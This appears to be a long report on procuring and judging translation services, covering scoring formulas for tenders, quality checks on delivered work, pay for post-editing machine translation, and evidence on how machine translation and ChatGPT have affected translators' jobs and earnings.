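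An LLM may also translate the same text differently each time, and an LLM that scores translations may change its score. Zamaraeva and colleagues measure the two kinds of variation separately. Suppose a buyer compares two systems using T translations from each and scores every translation E times. The variance of the difference between their average scores is then

2 × (variance between translations ÷ T + variance between scorings ÷ (T × E)).

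Scoring the same translation again reduces only the variance between scorings, not the variance between translations. Suppose the variance is 0.04 between translations and 0.08 between scorings. Scoring one translation four times can then establish a difference of 0.68 points or more, while scoring four translations once each can establish a difference of 0.48 or more with the same number of scorings.

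Suppliers may also take more care over a test than over ordinary work. When CEN-CENELEC bought translation for the first time, it gave shortlisted bidders a week to translate sample documents, which is long enough for an agency to use its best translator and have two people check the result. Buyers can guard against this by continuing to take samples after the contract starts, without telling the supplier which jobs will be checked.

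### The brief and the judge

People need to know what a translation is for before they can judge it. Professional translators ask for a brief that covers the purpose of the text, where it will appear and who will read it. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) notes that people outside the profession may not realise how important the brief is. Without one, one bidder might translate a pump manual for nurses and another for technicians, and the judge might mark one of them down for a choice the buyer never specified.

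A good brief can also improve machine translation. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), evaluators ranked five English translations of Japanese texts without seeing the Japanese. A ChatGPT translation that followed written specifications came first most often, and the official human translation came last most often. An error analysis produced broadly similar results, so the evaluators weren't simply choosing fluency over accuracy.

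Companies often ask employees who speak the language to judge translations. The medical technology company Mölnlycke asked 16 native speakers on its staff to rank eight translations of 100 English sentences. Seven were machine translations, and the company's experts had approved the eighth. In Czech, Italian, Norwegian and Polish, the staff ranked the approved translation first 27% to 42% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. In French, they did so 11% of the time.

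Fallgren, Zocca and Buffoni (2025), in *Experience Report*, can't tell whether the French machine translations were better or the three French reviewers lacked the right knowledge. The company had trouble finding people who knew both the language and the technical terms. Reviewers also saw sentences in isolation and had to rank all eight versions, even when several were identical. Showing reviewers whole documents and allowing ties would have made the results easier to interpret.

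Even professionals need a suitable scale for judging translations. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) describes one that eBay uses, which combines accuracy and fluency in a single score from 1 to 5. The top score is for a translation that "is (or seems to be) correct, complete, fluent". A judge who has the source text could give a separate mark for accuracy, which would show whether the translation is correct or only seems to be.

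*A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext* (2025) is a better model for a buyer's trial. Eight professional translators, with 2 to 19 years' experience, saw full source documents beside both companies' translations, without knowing which company had produced which. The main weakness was that some language directions had only one rater. Professionals differ so much in strictness that a buyer should use at least two and have each of them mark every bid.

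Organisations with their own translators can run a trial on real work. Western Uusimaa, a Finnish county responsible for health and social services, tested GPT-4 this way between March and June 2024. Its four translators corrected GPT-4's draft of about half of each text and translated the other half themselves. In *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care*, Martikainen, Smolander and colleagues found that correcting was 14% faster on average than translating. Results for individual translators ranged from 2% slower to 102% faster, so a trial with only one of them could have been misleading.

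In a second set of texts, the translators accepted only 11% of GPT-4's Finnish–Swedish segments unchanged. Translators may also change wording they merely dislike, so the other 89% did not necessarily contain errors a reader would care about.

### The score and the price

Public buyers usually convert quality and price into points. In an invented example, quality is worth up to 60 points and price up to 40. The cheapest bid gets all 40 price points, and every other bid gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price.

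| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per word | €0.10 | €0.05 |
| Price points | 20 | 40 |
| Inexperienced judge's quality mark | 95% (57 points) | 80% (48 points) |
| Total with inexperienced judge | 77 | 88 |
| Expert's quality mark | 95% (57 points) | 50% (30 points) |
| Total with expert | 77 | 70 |

The inexperienced judge sees that A is better but underestimates the difference. B wins with any quality mark above about 62%. On this judge's marks, B would still win by 86 to 81.5 even if quality counted for 70 points and price for 30. A minimum quality mark of 70% would rule B out if the expert did the marking, but not if the inexperienced judge did.

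The price formula can also let a losing bid change which company wins. If a third company offers machine translation at €0.01 a word and the inexperienced judge gives it 30% for quality, it scores 58. A now gets only 4 price points and B gets 8, for totals of 61 and 56, so A wins instead of B even though neither company's bid has changed. Buyers can avoid this by scoring each price against a fixed budget instead of the lowest bid.

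Translation buyers differ in how much weight they give to quality. *Evaluation of outsourced translations* (Strandvik, 2017) reports the European Commission's weights. The European Central Bank's appear in an award notice in the EU's tender journal, TED (2024). Bradford Council (2025) and the British statistics office, ONS (2026), gave theirs in replies to freedom of information requests.

| Buyer | Quality | Price | Social value |
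|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, as of 2017 | 70 | 30 | – |
| EU Translation Centre, legal texts into Bulgarian, 2024 | 70 | 30 | – |
| ONS, 2024 | 60 | 40 | – |
| Bradford Council, 2024 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| ECB, contracts from 2025 | 50 | 50 | – |

Price can separate bidders more than quality does, even when quality carries more weight. Bradford received 11 bids for translation. Their quality scores ranged from 30 to 42.5 out of 50, while their price scores ranged from 11.43 to 40 out of 40.

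The winner scored 79.50 and the runner-up 79.17. The runner-up had 5 more points for quality, but the winner had 5.33 more for price. Quality scores were all multiples of 2.5, so the runner-up would have won if the judges had marked it one step higher. Moving two points of weight from price to quality would also have changed the result.

Bradford Council may still have chosen well. Its scores fit the price formula in the example above, and if it used that formula, the runner-up charged 20% more than the winner. The council published the scores without the work behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether the runner-up's extra quality was worth the higher price.

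The weights given to price and quality affect who wins a contract only if suppliers compete for it. ONS received a single bid in 2024, which got full marks for price and 50 out of 60 for quality. In 2025 it awarded a Welsh translation contract worth up to £300,000 without competition. The nuclear regulator ONR (2026) buys language services through a central government agreement and has held no tender of its own. Between October 2025 and its reply in 2026, it accepted eight quotes from one approved supplier, at £80 to £130 a task.

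Larger buyers have the resources to test bidders directly. The ECB based its quality score on written tests. The European Commission gave bidders for its current contracts online tests in language and project management, according to GALA's *New call for tender for translation services (TRAD23)*. The Commission outsources around a million pages a year and told bidders "We value quality over price" in its *TRAD23* (2023). Prices still differed considerably. Slator's *Trad 23 Translation Contract* lists €12 to €19.75 a page for English into Romanian, and €60 to €65.19 for English into Irish.

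### Checks after delivery

Even good tests can't show how a supplier will perform once it has the contract, and checks on delivered work can also mislead. Under the Commission's contracts from 2012 to 2016, its own translators marked a 10% sample of every outsourced translation. They recorded each error's type and whether it seriously affected the text's usability, then gave the translation one of five grades. A contractor's grades affected its ranking, and therefore how much work it received.

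Evaluators graded almost 95% of the Commission's sampled outsourced translations "good" or "very good", which should have meant they were ready to use. But the Commission's staff also checked two-thirds of all outsourced pages beyond the sample. Strandvik, a quality manager there, gives several reasons for the high grades. Evaluators had too little time to check thoroughly, so some gave contractors the benefit of the doubt. Some gave good grades to translations that were a useful starting point, even though they needed correcting throughout. Others were lenient because they sympathised with freelancers.

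These evaluators were professional translators, so hiring qualified judges doesn't guarantee honest marks. The buyer must also pay for enough time and define what each grade means.

Some of the extra checking made sense. If a translation contains one serious mistake, a random 10% sample will miss it 90% of the time. Staff didn't want to rely on a sample for draft laws, and the EU's Court of Justice revised outsourced translations of its rulings in full.

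The European Commission now rates translations from 0% to 100%, with 100% meaning ready to publish without any correction. This definition leaves less room for calling a draft good because it is useful, but it doesn't give evaluators any more time. Under the Commission's *Your Guide to Working with DGT* (2025), contractors lose 80% of the fee if a translation is rated below 20%, though they can object first.

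The European Parliament checks every outsourced translation before paying. It halves the fee for unsatisfactory work and pays nothing for unacceptable work, as European Parliament's *Quality Handbook for the External Contractors of DG Translation* (2024) explains. Evaluators mark errors in a random sample. European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) sets the penalty at 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, multiplied by a weight for the type of error. The final mark is

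100 − 100 × total penalties ÷ number of characters in the sample.

With a weight of 1 and a sample of 1,500 characters (perhaps 250 words), a translation loses 3.3 points for a minor error, 10 for a major error and all 100 for a critical error. This is much better than a scale that counts a dangerous mistake the same as five small ones. A sample of 15,000 characters is more likely to include a critical error, but the same error would take off only 10 points. A buyer worried about rare, dangerous mistakes could instead fail any translation with a critical error, whatever the sample size.

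Buyers can also use quality checks to decide who gets the next job. CdT, the EU's Translation Centre, moves contractors up or down its ranking according to the quality of their work. A company without its own translators could do something similar by paying an independent linguist to check random pages from each supplier. The linguist would need the source text and enough time to read it.

### Organisations that never hold a tender

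Much machine translation involves no purchase. For *Reaching multilingual communities*, Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez surveyed charities, community organisations and councils in England's West Midlands between March 2024 and April 2025. They received 45 usable responses, mostly from managers, and some respondents skipped questions.

Of 41 respondents, 24 said their organisation used machine translation. Google Translate was by far the most common tool. Only 5 of 36 said their organisation had a translation policy, and only 2 of 34 had received training. Of 34 respondents, 20 considered machine translation accurate, but 19 used it because they had no better alternative and 11 because it served their purpose well.

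Many of these organisations would probably have had no translation otherwise, so no translator lost work. Of 40 respondents, 17 said their organisation published its website in only one language.

Some uses were still risky. Six charity respondents said their organisation used uncorrected machine translation for legal content on its website. Half of the charity respondents and five of the seven from councils weren't sure whether particular teams relied heavily on machine translation, and managers can't arrange checks on translations they don't know about.

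The survey is small, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. A larger survey of 2,520 public service professionals in Britain also found little guidance on machine translation. A third had used it at work, and 72% said workplace training had never mentioned it. Wang (2025) cites these results in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*.

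### Replacement decisions and failures

Public bodies sometimes have a strong financial reason to replace translators. In 2021 a children's therapy service at Swindon Council had about 400 documents translated, at an average cost of £160 each. *Council slashes translation costs with machine learning* (Wray, 2023) reports that by 2023 the council had built a machine translation system that cost 7p per document. For 400 documents, the bill would fall from £64,000 to £28. The council could pay a professional £40 to check each document and still save about £48,000.

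A Canadian federal agency has proposed replacing the translators who correct machine translations of weather alerts. Western Standard reports that the agency wants to assess AI systems that can handle technical weather terms under tight deadlines. A storm warning could be dangerous if it is mistranslated or arrives too late, so the agency should compare the AI's mistakes with the delays and mistakes of the present service, particularly during severe storms, when alerts can rise sharply.

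Wang searched news reports for translation failures in public services. In 2020 the Australian government used Google Translate for some of its COVID-19 information. One message in Chinese was meant to say "Information in your language" but read more like "Use your language supplied information". In 2023 the Haitian Creole help page of an app for people seeking asylum in the United States was largely a string of letters without spaces.

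Any reader of these languages could have spotted such mistakes before publication, so the most likely explanation is that nobody checked. The cases provide little evidence about tests that buyers run but misinterpret. They also involve older systems, and because they were found by searching for failures, they don't show how common such failures are.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a buyer choosing the wrong translation service because it misjudged quality. Proving one would require the marks that decided the purchase and an independent assessment of work by both the winner and a losing bidder. Bradford has published only the marks. The Commission's case comes closest, because its evaluators gave good grades to translations that needed extensive correction, and those grades helped decide which contractors got more work. But Commission staff corrected many of the texts, and Strandvik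 doesn't show that better contractors lost work.

The evidence that poor evaluation leads to bad purchases therefore comes mainly from experiments with raters and calculations like those above. The link is plausible, but nobody knows how often such purchases happen. Buyers can't report mistakes they don't notice, and those who do notice one may prefer to keep quiet. There is equally little evidence on the opposite mistake, paying for human translation when a machine would have been good enough.

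### Sorting texts by the harm an error could do

Checking everything equally would waste money, because a check is worth buying only if it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an LLM's translation of the pump manual has a 12% chance of containing a dangerous mistake, which would cost the distributor €10,000. A professional who catches 65% of such mistakes reduces the expected loss by 0.12 × 0.65 × €10,000, or €780, so a €500 check is worth buying even before counting the harm to patients. If a mistake in the parts list would cost only €100, the same check would reduce the expected loss by only €7.80.

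Fallgren and colleagues advise companies to introduce machine translation with simple, low-risk texts. Several organisations already set different rules for different kinds of text. The European Commission's *Translation Quality Info Sheets for Contractors* (2017) sets separate requirements for each kind of document, starting with legal ones. Mc Donagh reports in *Government bodies to spend €10.5m hiring external contractors to translate documents* that Irish government bodies plan to spend €10.5 million over four years on translation into Irish and won't allow AI or machine-aided translation of legal texts.

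Sorting by type of document is cheap but crude, because the seriousness of an error can vary within a document. Strandvik points out that a wrong date on page 55 of a report may not matter, while a wrong date for a law to take effect is serious. The pump manual probably has pages about recycling the packaging and pages about doses. Someone at the distributor who knows the pump could identify the pages where an error would be dangerous, without reading German, and pay a second linguist to check only those.

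### Standards and disclosure

A buyer can require suppliers to follow ISO 17100, with its compulsory check by a reviser. This is probably the simplest protection for a company that can't judge translations itself. If the reviser charges €0.03 a word, the check adds €300 to the price of the pump manual. But the standard governs how an agency works, so an agency can follow it and still deliver a poor translation. A buyer who accepts machine drafts should also ask for ISO 18587, the post-editing standard, and specify whether a second linguist will check the post-editor's work.

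A newer standard, ISO 5060 from 2024, deals with evaluating translations. ISO designed it to be fairly simple and to cover human translation, post-edited machine translation and raw machine output. It gives guidance on evaluators' qualifications, sampling, and using error types and penalty points to calculate a score. A small company could cite it in a contract instead of inventing its own method, but would still have to pay a qualified evaluator.

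A cheaper option is a contract that requires the supplier to disclose which parts were machine-translated, who corrected them and whether anyone compared the result with the source. This helps the buyer decide what to check and what price is fair. Like a ban on machine translation, the requirement may be hard to enforce, because the buyer often can't tell from the finished text whether the supplier used a machine. In a trial, the buyer should withhold this information from the judges until they have finished marking, because it can affect their opinions.

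### Translators' interest in the verdict

Professional translators who judge machine translation may benefit from finding fault with it, and so may translation companies. PAB Languages Centre's *AI in Translation* (2026) warns organisations against bypassing professional translators and lists false confidence in "good enough" output among the risks. A manager who has already promised savings from AI has an interest in finding the output acceptable.

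Buyers can reduce the problem while still using expert judges. They can hide where each translation came from, pay the judge the same fee whatever the verdict, and bar the judge from bidding for the work. They can also require an explanation of every serious error, alongside the source passage, and ask a second professional to confirm any error that would change the decision. Checking ten disputed passages costs far less than having another person mark the whole trial.

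The distributor could also test the judge by asking one linguist to insert ten known mistakes into the sample, such as a changed dose or warning, before the judge sees it. If the judge finds only four, a clean report on the rest of the text is weak evidence that it's accurate. If the judge finds nine but also reports twenty serious errors that a second linguist can't confirm, the distributor should be wary of the judge's opinion of the machine.

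## Post-editing and the fall in pay per word

A buyer who thinks a machine draft is nearly good enough may still pay a translator to correct it, but will expect to pay less than for a new translation. The discount depends on how much time the buyer thinks the draft saves. If the pump distributor believes that a translator works twice as fast with a machine draft, half the usual rate will seem fair to them.

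Suppose a translator charges €0.10 a word and translates 300 words an hour, earning €30 an hour. If post-editing pays half that rate, the translator has to correct 600 words an hour to earn the same. At 450 words an hour, the translator earns only €22.50 an hour. If the rate is cut by a fraction d, the translator must work 1/(1 − d) times as fast to keep the same hourly income.

| Discount | Speed needed | Words an hour in this example |
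|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 375 |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 500 |
| 50% | 2 times | 600 |
| 75% | 4 times | 1,200 |

The translator who manages 450 words an hour works 50% faster than before, but the buyer halved the rate per word, as if speed had doubled. Hourly income is therefore 1.5/2, or 75%, of what it was. If the draft had doubled the translator's speed, hourly income would have stayed the same.

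A translator who works 50% faster saves a third of the time, which justifies a discount of 33%, not 50%.

The belief that a technology speeds up translation can lower the price even if it's false. An American Translators Association (ATA) article from around 2018 argued that clients expect lower prices from any technology said to improve efficiency, whether or not it does. In *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), an article about four translators and interpreters on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Chinese patent translator Pan Ting said AI doesn't necessarily work, but people use it as an argument for pushing prices down.

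### Discounts, edits and hours

Buyers and agencies pay for post-editing in three main ways. They can pay the per-word rate minus a fixed discount, pay according to how much of the draft the translator changes, or pay by the hour. The choice matters most when the draft is worse than expected.

Suppose the same translator corrects the 10,000-word pump manual. The table compares a 50% discount, a scheme that pays 30% of the full rate for light editing and 80% for heavy editing, and an hourly rate of €30. All the figures are invented.

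| | Good draft, 800 words an hour | Bad draft, 350 words an hour | Draft with few errors that are hard to find, 400 words an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount | €500 (€40 an hour) | €500 (€17.50 an hour) | €500 (€20 an hour) |
| Amount edited | €300 (€24 an hour) | €800 (€28 an hour) | €300 (€12 an hour) |
| Hourly rate | €375 (€30 an hour) | €857 (€30 an hour) | €750 (€30 an hour) |

With a fixed discount, the translator bears the risk of a bad draft and keeps the gain from a good one. Translators who can read the draft before accepting the job can turn down the worst ones, but some post-editors in Belgium complain that poor drafts arrive without warning and the rate stays the same.

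Hourly pay moves the risk to the buyer, who then has to trust the translator's timesheet. The purchasing manager can't judge whether 25 hours was reasonable, just as they can't judge whether the translation is accurate. Tracking software could help, but *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models*, from GALA, an international trade association for the language industry, points out that someone has to decide whether pauses and research count as work, and that translators may find the monitoring intrusive.

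When pay depends on the amount edited, translators earn more for a draft that needs a lot of rewriting, but not for one that needs a lot of checking. Nobody knows the price until the work is finished. In *Is it reasonable with a deduction on 1/3 of original invoice amount*, a post on the translators' forum ProZ.com, Pettersson asked about a client who wanted to cut an invoice by a third after software had compared the finished text with machine output. Another translator asked why post-editing terms should apply at all if the client had ordered a translation.

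For *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium in the summer of 2024. Of the 81 who named the best way to charge for post-editing, 59 chose an hourly rate. But of 79 agency arrangements that respondents described, 63 used a rate per source word and only 9 used an hourly rate. Agencies also applied translation-memory discounts in 80% of cases, and some translators said they had to correct certain segments without pay.

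A compromise is to time the translator for an hour and then set a rate per word. If the translator normally earns €30 an hour and corrects 450 words in the timed hour, the rate is €0.067. The drawback is that each new subject, language or translator needs a new test.

### What the amount edited leaves out

The usual measure of editing is edit distance, roughly the smallest number of character changes needed to turn the draft into the final version, divided by the length of the text. Correcting "milligrams" to "micrograms" in "The pump delivers 5 milligrams per minute" changes three characters, about 7% of the sentence. This measure doesn't count the translator's work in reading the German, noticing the mistake and perhaps checking the dose elsewhere in the manual.

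A correct sentence has an edit distance of zero, but the translator still has to compare it with the German to know that it is correct. People read roughly 200 to 330 words a minute, so reading both versions of the pump manual once would take 60 to 100 minutes. If the draft were perfect, a scheme that paid only for changes would pay nothing for that reading. As GALA notes, it would also give the translator a reason to change wording that was already good enough.

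In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) analysed 12,641 post-editing jobs at TranslateMedia, a language company, to see how closely edit distance, a count of the changes made, was related to speed. The correlation was −0.37, where −1 would mean that more editing always went with slower work and 0 would mean no relation. It weakened to −0.19 when the count included edits to sentences from the translation memory. Some agencies use edit distance to set translators' pay, but Terribile concludes that the results don't support this.

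Software that highlights likely mistakes may not make checking faster. *QE4PE* (2025) tested such highlights with translators working from English into Italian and Dutch. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of those who used highlights worked more slowly with them than without them, some by as much as half. They did the work without highlights later, so practice may explain part of the difference. Speed depended more on the individual translator than on the kind of highlighting.

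### How much faster post-editing is

The largest study of working translators, by Terribile, covers 90 million words and 879 linguists in 11 language pairs from January 2019 to June 2021, before LLMs came into general use. Post-editing was 66% faster than translation on average, but the gain varied greatly by language. The table also includes some smaller studies and shows the per-word discount at which a translator's hourly income would stay the same.

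| Texts | Change in speed | Break-even discount |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateMedia, English–French | +130% | 57% |
| TranslateMedia, all 11 language pairs | +66% | 40% |
| Banking and finance, German–French, 2019 | +60% | 37% |
| A novel, 2018 | +36% | 27% |
| Finnish county services, GPT-4, 2024 | +14% | 12% |
| Banking and finance, German–Italian, 2019 | +9% | 8% |
| TranslateMedia, English–Swedish | −7% | None |

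English–Swedish translators would need a rate about 8% higher for post-editing than for ordinary translation to earn the same per hour. A uniform 40% discount across languages would raise English–French translators' hourly income by 38% and cut English–Swedish translators' hourly income by 44%.

A few extreme jobs can distort an average. In English–Polish, post-editing looked 18% faster, but after Terribile removed unusually fast jobs, which made up 11% of the post-editing total, post-editing was 4% slower. One of the removed jobs was recorded at 9,721 words an hour, about as fast as anyone could read both texts without correcting anything. That record is almost certainly wrong, but some of the other fast jobs may have been genuine.

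The 66% probably overstates the gain for two other reasons. TranslateMedia's managers chose which texts to post-edit, and tended to pick well-structured, repetitive ones that may have been easier to translate anyway. The software also stopped timing after two minutes without activity, so it left out longer periods of research.

Research time can make a big difference to the fair rate. For example, 1,000 words might take two hours to translate plus half an hour of research. If post-editing is 66% faster but the research takes as long as before, the total falls from 2.5 hours to 1.7. The translator is then 47% faster overall, and the break-even discount is 32% instead of 40%.

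The second linguist, who revised the finished text, also worked 38% faster on post-edited translations than on human ones, although the company asked for the same quality. Terribile's data can't show whether the post-edited texts needed fewer corrections or revisers took less care over them.

Speed gains have probably grown as models have improved. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks to do with the help of one of 13 LLMs or none. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made translators 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. An agency would cancel the gain from speed if it cut its rate per word by 11% for each tenfold increase.

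The benefits in this experiment were four times larger for less skilled translators, which makes it hard to set a single fair discount. If LLMs make a skilled translator 15% faster and a less skilled one 60% faster, a 25% discount means the skilled translator earns 14% less per hour and the less skilled one earns 20% more. Skilled translators then have more reason to leave the market, as sellers of good cars do in Akerlof's model of the used-car market.

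The other recent trials, with the Finnish county's translators and with US government texts, gave more modest or less precise results. A translator who gives a 50% discount must work twice as fast to earn the same per hour, and none of these studies shows that a typical translator can now do that in every language.

### Rates in Belgium, Germany and China

In Belgium, agencies paid about 40% less on average for post-editing than for translation. The table shows average rates for the four language pairs with at least five respondents for each service. The rates are rounded to the nearest cent, so the speeds are approximate.

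| Language pair | Translation, per word | Post-editing, per word | Speed needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | €0.09 | €0.05 | 1.8 times |
| Dutch–French | €0.10 | €0.06 | 1.7 times |
| English–Dutch | €0.09 | €0.05 | 1.8 times |
| French–Dutch | €0.09 | €0.05 | 1.8 times |

The average discount happens to match the break-even point for TranslateMedia's average speed gain, but results vary by language. TranslateMedia's English–French post-editors were typically more than twice as fast as its translators, so at these Belgian rates they would earn more per hour than before. Its English–Dutch post-editors were typically 55% to 70% faster and would earn somewhat less than before. This comparison involves different people and texts, and it doesn't allow for research time.

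Only 21% of the Belgian freelancers who post-edited for agencies were satisfied with the income from it, compared with 33% for translation. They complained about low rates, discounts, unreliable drafts and dull work. Some of this dissatisfaction would remain even if hourly pay had not fallen.

Some translators keep the time savings for themselves by using machine translation without telling the client and charging the full translation rate. They can do this because the buyer cannot see how the work was done. Of the Belgian respondents, 60% said they never did this, 27% rarely or sometimes, and 12% often or always. Several who answered "never" added that they did use machine translation for ideas or for occasional segments, so the extent of the practice depends on what counts as post-editing.

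German-language publishers have tried a much larger discount. In *Achtung, Übersetzungslektor*innen* (2025), VFLL, the German association of freelance editors, warns that publishers are asking freelancers to post-edit books at the rates for editing a finished translation. Translation usually pays about four times as much per page, so a post-editor would have to work about four times as fast as a translator to earn the same per hour. VFLL argues that post-editing a book takes nearly as much effort as translating it, but it gives no timings and represents the people who would do this work.

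The German literary translators' association (VdÜ, 2016) found an average fee of €18.53 for a standard page of moderately difficult text. A quarter of that is about €4.60. A translation contract can also include a share of the income if the book sells well and payments from a copyright collecting society, which an editing contract may not.

In China, Anna, who founded a translation company in 2017, told Huxiu that her best written work used to bring in ¥350 to ¥500 per 1,000 characters. Most clients will now pay only ¥150 to ¥200, or less. Pan Ting said agencies had been cutting rates since 2024, by ¥5 to ¥15 at a time. They had also begun deducting repeated words, and many now sent her AI drafts to correct. She often sees offers of ¥30 to ¥40, whereas beginners typically got ¥80 to ¥120 in 2019.

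These are a few people's recollections, and AI wasn't the only change. Foreign companies had scaled back in China, and many new English graduates were competing for work. Some prices have also held up. Pan Ting gets ¥200 from direct clients, and another of the four refuses anything below ¥250.

### Rates before language models

Translators' rates were already stagnating before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In Belgium, agencies paid about €0.10 a word in both 2018 and 2024, which was a cut after inflation. Rates from direct clients fell from €0.13 to €0.12.

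German book translators' fees also fell in real terms. Their average fee per page rose by 2.9% between 2020 and 2023, according to VdÜ (2026), while inflation reduced the value of money by almost 17%. If prices rose by 17%, the real fall was about 12%. VdÜ says page fees have been falling in real terms for decades, despite a 2002 law meant to strengthen authors and translators in contract negotiations.

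Online marketplaces pushed prices down in the cheapest part of the market. Garcia (2015), in *Cloud marketplaces*, recorded the rates several of them advertised in January 2014. The lowest rates paid to translators were $0.01 a word at TextMaster, $0.03 at Gengo, $0.05 at One Hour Translation and $0.06 at SpeakLike. TextMaster charged the client $0.03, so the translator received a third of the price, compared with three-quarters at SpeakLike.

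American evidence is harder to find because antitrust law prevents members of professional associations from discussing specific rates, according to the American Translators Association (ATA). ATA's article relies on translators' complaints that their expenses were rising while rates stood still. The article attributes the stagnant rates to competition from countries with lower living costs, agencies that undercut each other, easy entry to the profession and clients who can't judge quality, as well as technology.

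LLMs therefore can't have started the decline, though they may have deepened it. Older machine translation probably contributed. In a 2019 survey of the European language industry, companies and individual translators named price pressure as the main negative trend, with machine translation and post-editing among its major causes.

### The agencies' case for lower rates

Agencies can argue that a discount only passes on time the translator has really saved. In Scansani and Mhedhbi (2020), in *How do LSPs compute MT discounts?*, two employees of the language company Acolad explain how it tried to measure this. A translator post-edits 5,000 words at the full translation rate while recording the time. The company then calculates the share of the normal rate to pay as

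1 ÷ (1 + increase in speed).

This is the break-even rule in another form. A second linguist scores how much editing each sentence in another sample needs, and Acolad averages the two results. The rates for four machine translation systems were 63%, 63%, 73% and 81% of the full rate, or discounts of 19% to 37%. Acolad also added a small margin in the translator's favour.

The method's weakness is that Acolad, to save money, assumed every translator worked at 357 words an hour without a machine instead of measuring their actual speed. Suppose a translator normally manages 500 words an hour and post-edits 567. The real gain is 13%, but Acolad's formula would put it at 59% and set pay at 63% of the normal rate per word, so the translator's hourly income would fall by 29%.

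Translators don't always find post-editing easier than translating, either. Scansani and Mhedhbi describe an earlier experiment that offered translators a choice between translating 1,000 words and post-editing them for less. The researchers raised the pay for post-editing until at least three-quarters of the translators chose it. In some languages, that many chose it only when it paid more than translation.

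The other argument for lower rates is that some texts would otherwise get no human correction. If the distributor values raw machine output at €0.08 a word and a corrected version at €0.15, correction is worth €0.07 a word to it, and it will publish the raw output if the translator insists on €0.10. If the translator accepts €0.05 and the agency takes €0.02, someone who knows German will at least read the manual.

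This could happen, since some buyers already treat human correction as an optional extra. But the argument works only if the translator can do a proper check at that price. A translator who needs to check 600 words an hour to break even, but can properly check only 450, can make up the difference by comparing fewer sentences with the German. The distributor would then pay for a full check and get a partial one, and might not notice because the English would read just as well.

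It also doesn't justify whatever discount an agency chooses. Moorkens and colleagues argue that translators object less to machine translation than to how companies use it, including by imposing poorly paid post-editing without negotiation. An agency that wanted to show its rates were fair could publish the working times they are based on. TranslateMedia's software already recorded the speed of every job, and those records would have supported a large discount for English–French and none for English–Swedish.

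## What has happened to translators' jobs and earnings

A fair rate for post-editing protects a translator's income only if there is enough work. A translator whose rate stays at €30 an hour loses 43% of their income if their paid hours drop from 35 to 20 a week.

Lost work is harder to measure than lower rates because freelancers usually lose it gradually. An agency that used to contact them every week may start writing once a month without explaining why. The cause could be AI, a cheaper rival or a client that has stopped exporting. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that compare translators with similar workers whom AI affected less, or that compare more affected places with less affected ones. Official job counts cover the whole occupation but don't identify the cause of a change, and surveys mostly record the beliefs of translators who chose to reply.

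### Google Translate and American jobs

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. They used local interest in Google Translate to gauge how much people relied on machine translation. Employment of translators and interpreters did worse where interest was higher. Frey, an economist at Oxford, estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been.

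The estimate counts jobs that were never created rather than jobs that people lost. The country had about 78,300 jobs for translators and interpreters in 2023, according to Slator. By this estimate, it would have had about 106,000 without machine translation, so the technology had cut the total by roughly a quarter.

Comparing places in this way can mislead. If a new factory brings foreign workers to a city, they may use Google Translate while the local hospital hires interpreters for them. Machine translation use and translators' jobs then rise together, even if machine translation is reducing translators' work elsewhere in the city. Conversely, if a town's only translation agency closes, its clients may turn to Google Translate, which then looks like the cause of the closure.

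Frey and Llanos-Paredes tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people in a place use Google Translate but has no other connection with translators' jobs. They then looked only at the differences in use that this factor explains. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where Google Translate should have made no difference. An apparent effect there would suggest that the method was picking up something else.

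These checks are fairly convincing evidence that machine translation hurt employment more in some places than in others. The national total of 28,000 is less certain. Translators work by email, so when a company in Ohio drops a translator in Texas, the job disappears from a place that the comparison may count as little affected. The total also depends on an estimate of how many translators there would have been without machine translation, and no American city was without it.

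The study covers mostly older technology. ChatGPT appeared only 13 months before the end of 2023, so the result can't show how language models have affected demand for translators. It does show that machine translation reduced that demand when professionals still found its output clearly worse than human work. Buyers may have used it mainly for texts where the lower quality didn't matter, or they may not have noticed the difference, and we can't tell which from job counts.

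Employers in areas that used machine translation heavily also advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The decline was smaller in IT and engineering. The overall decline in these advertisements supports the main result, because a flaw in the count of translators wouldn't produce the same pattern in advertisements for other jobs.

### Freelancers before and after ChatGPT

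*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) studied freelancers on a large online platform using difference-in-differences. This method measures how much one group changed after an event, then subtracts the change in a similar group that the event should not have affected. For example, if translators' earnings fell by 20% and the other group's fell by 5%, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 15 percentage points.

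The researchers compared translators with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could hardly do, before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They matched translators with designers who had similar experience, prices and client ratings and had completed a similar number of jobs, which left 2,276 people. Between January and October 2023, the translators accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs than expected from the comparison, and earned 29.7% less from them.

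The two groups had followed similar trends in the months before the release, which makes the comparison more believable. The gap in jobs then widened from about 7% in January 2023 to about 12% in September and October, perhaps because clients needed time to find out what ChatGPT could do. A journal published the study in 2026, as *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*.

The estimated fall of 29.7% is imprecise. Chance alone leaves a range of about 19% to 39%. The estimate was about 24% when the researchers allowed each occupation its own trend over time, and about 15% when they built the comparison group differently.

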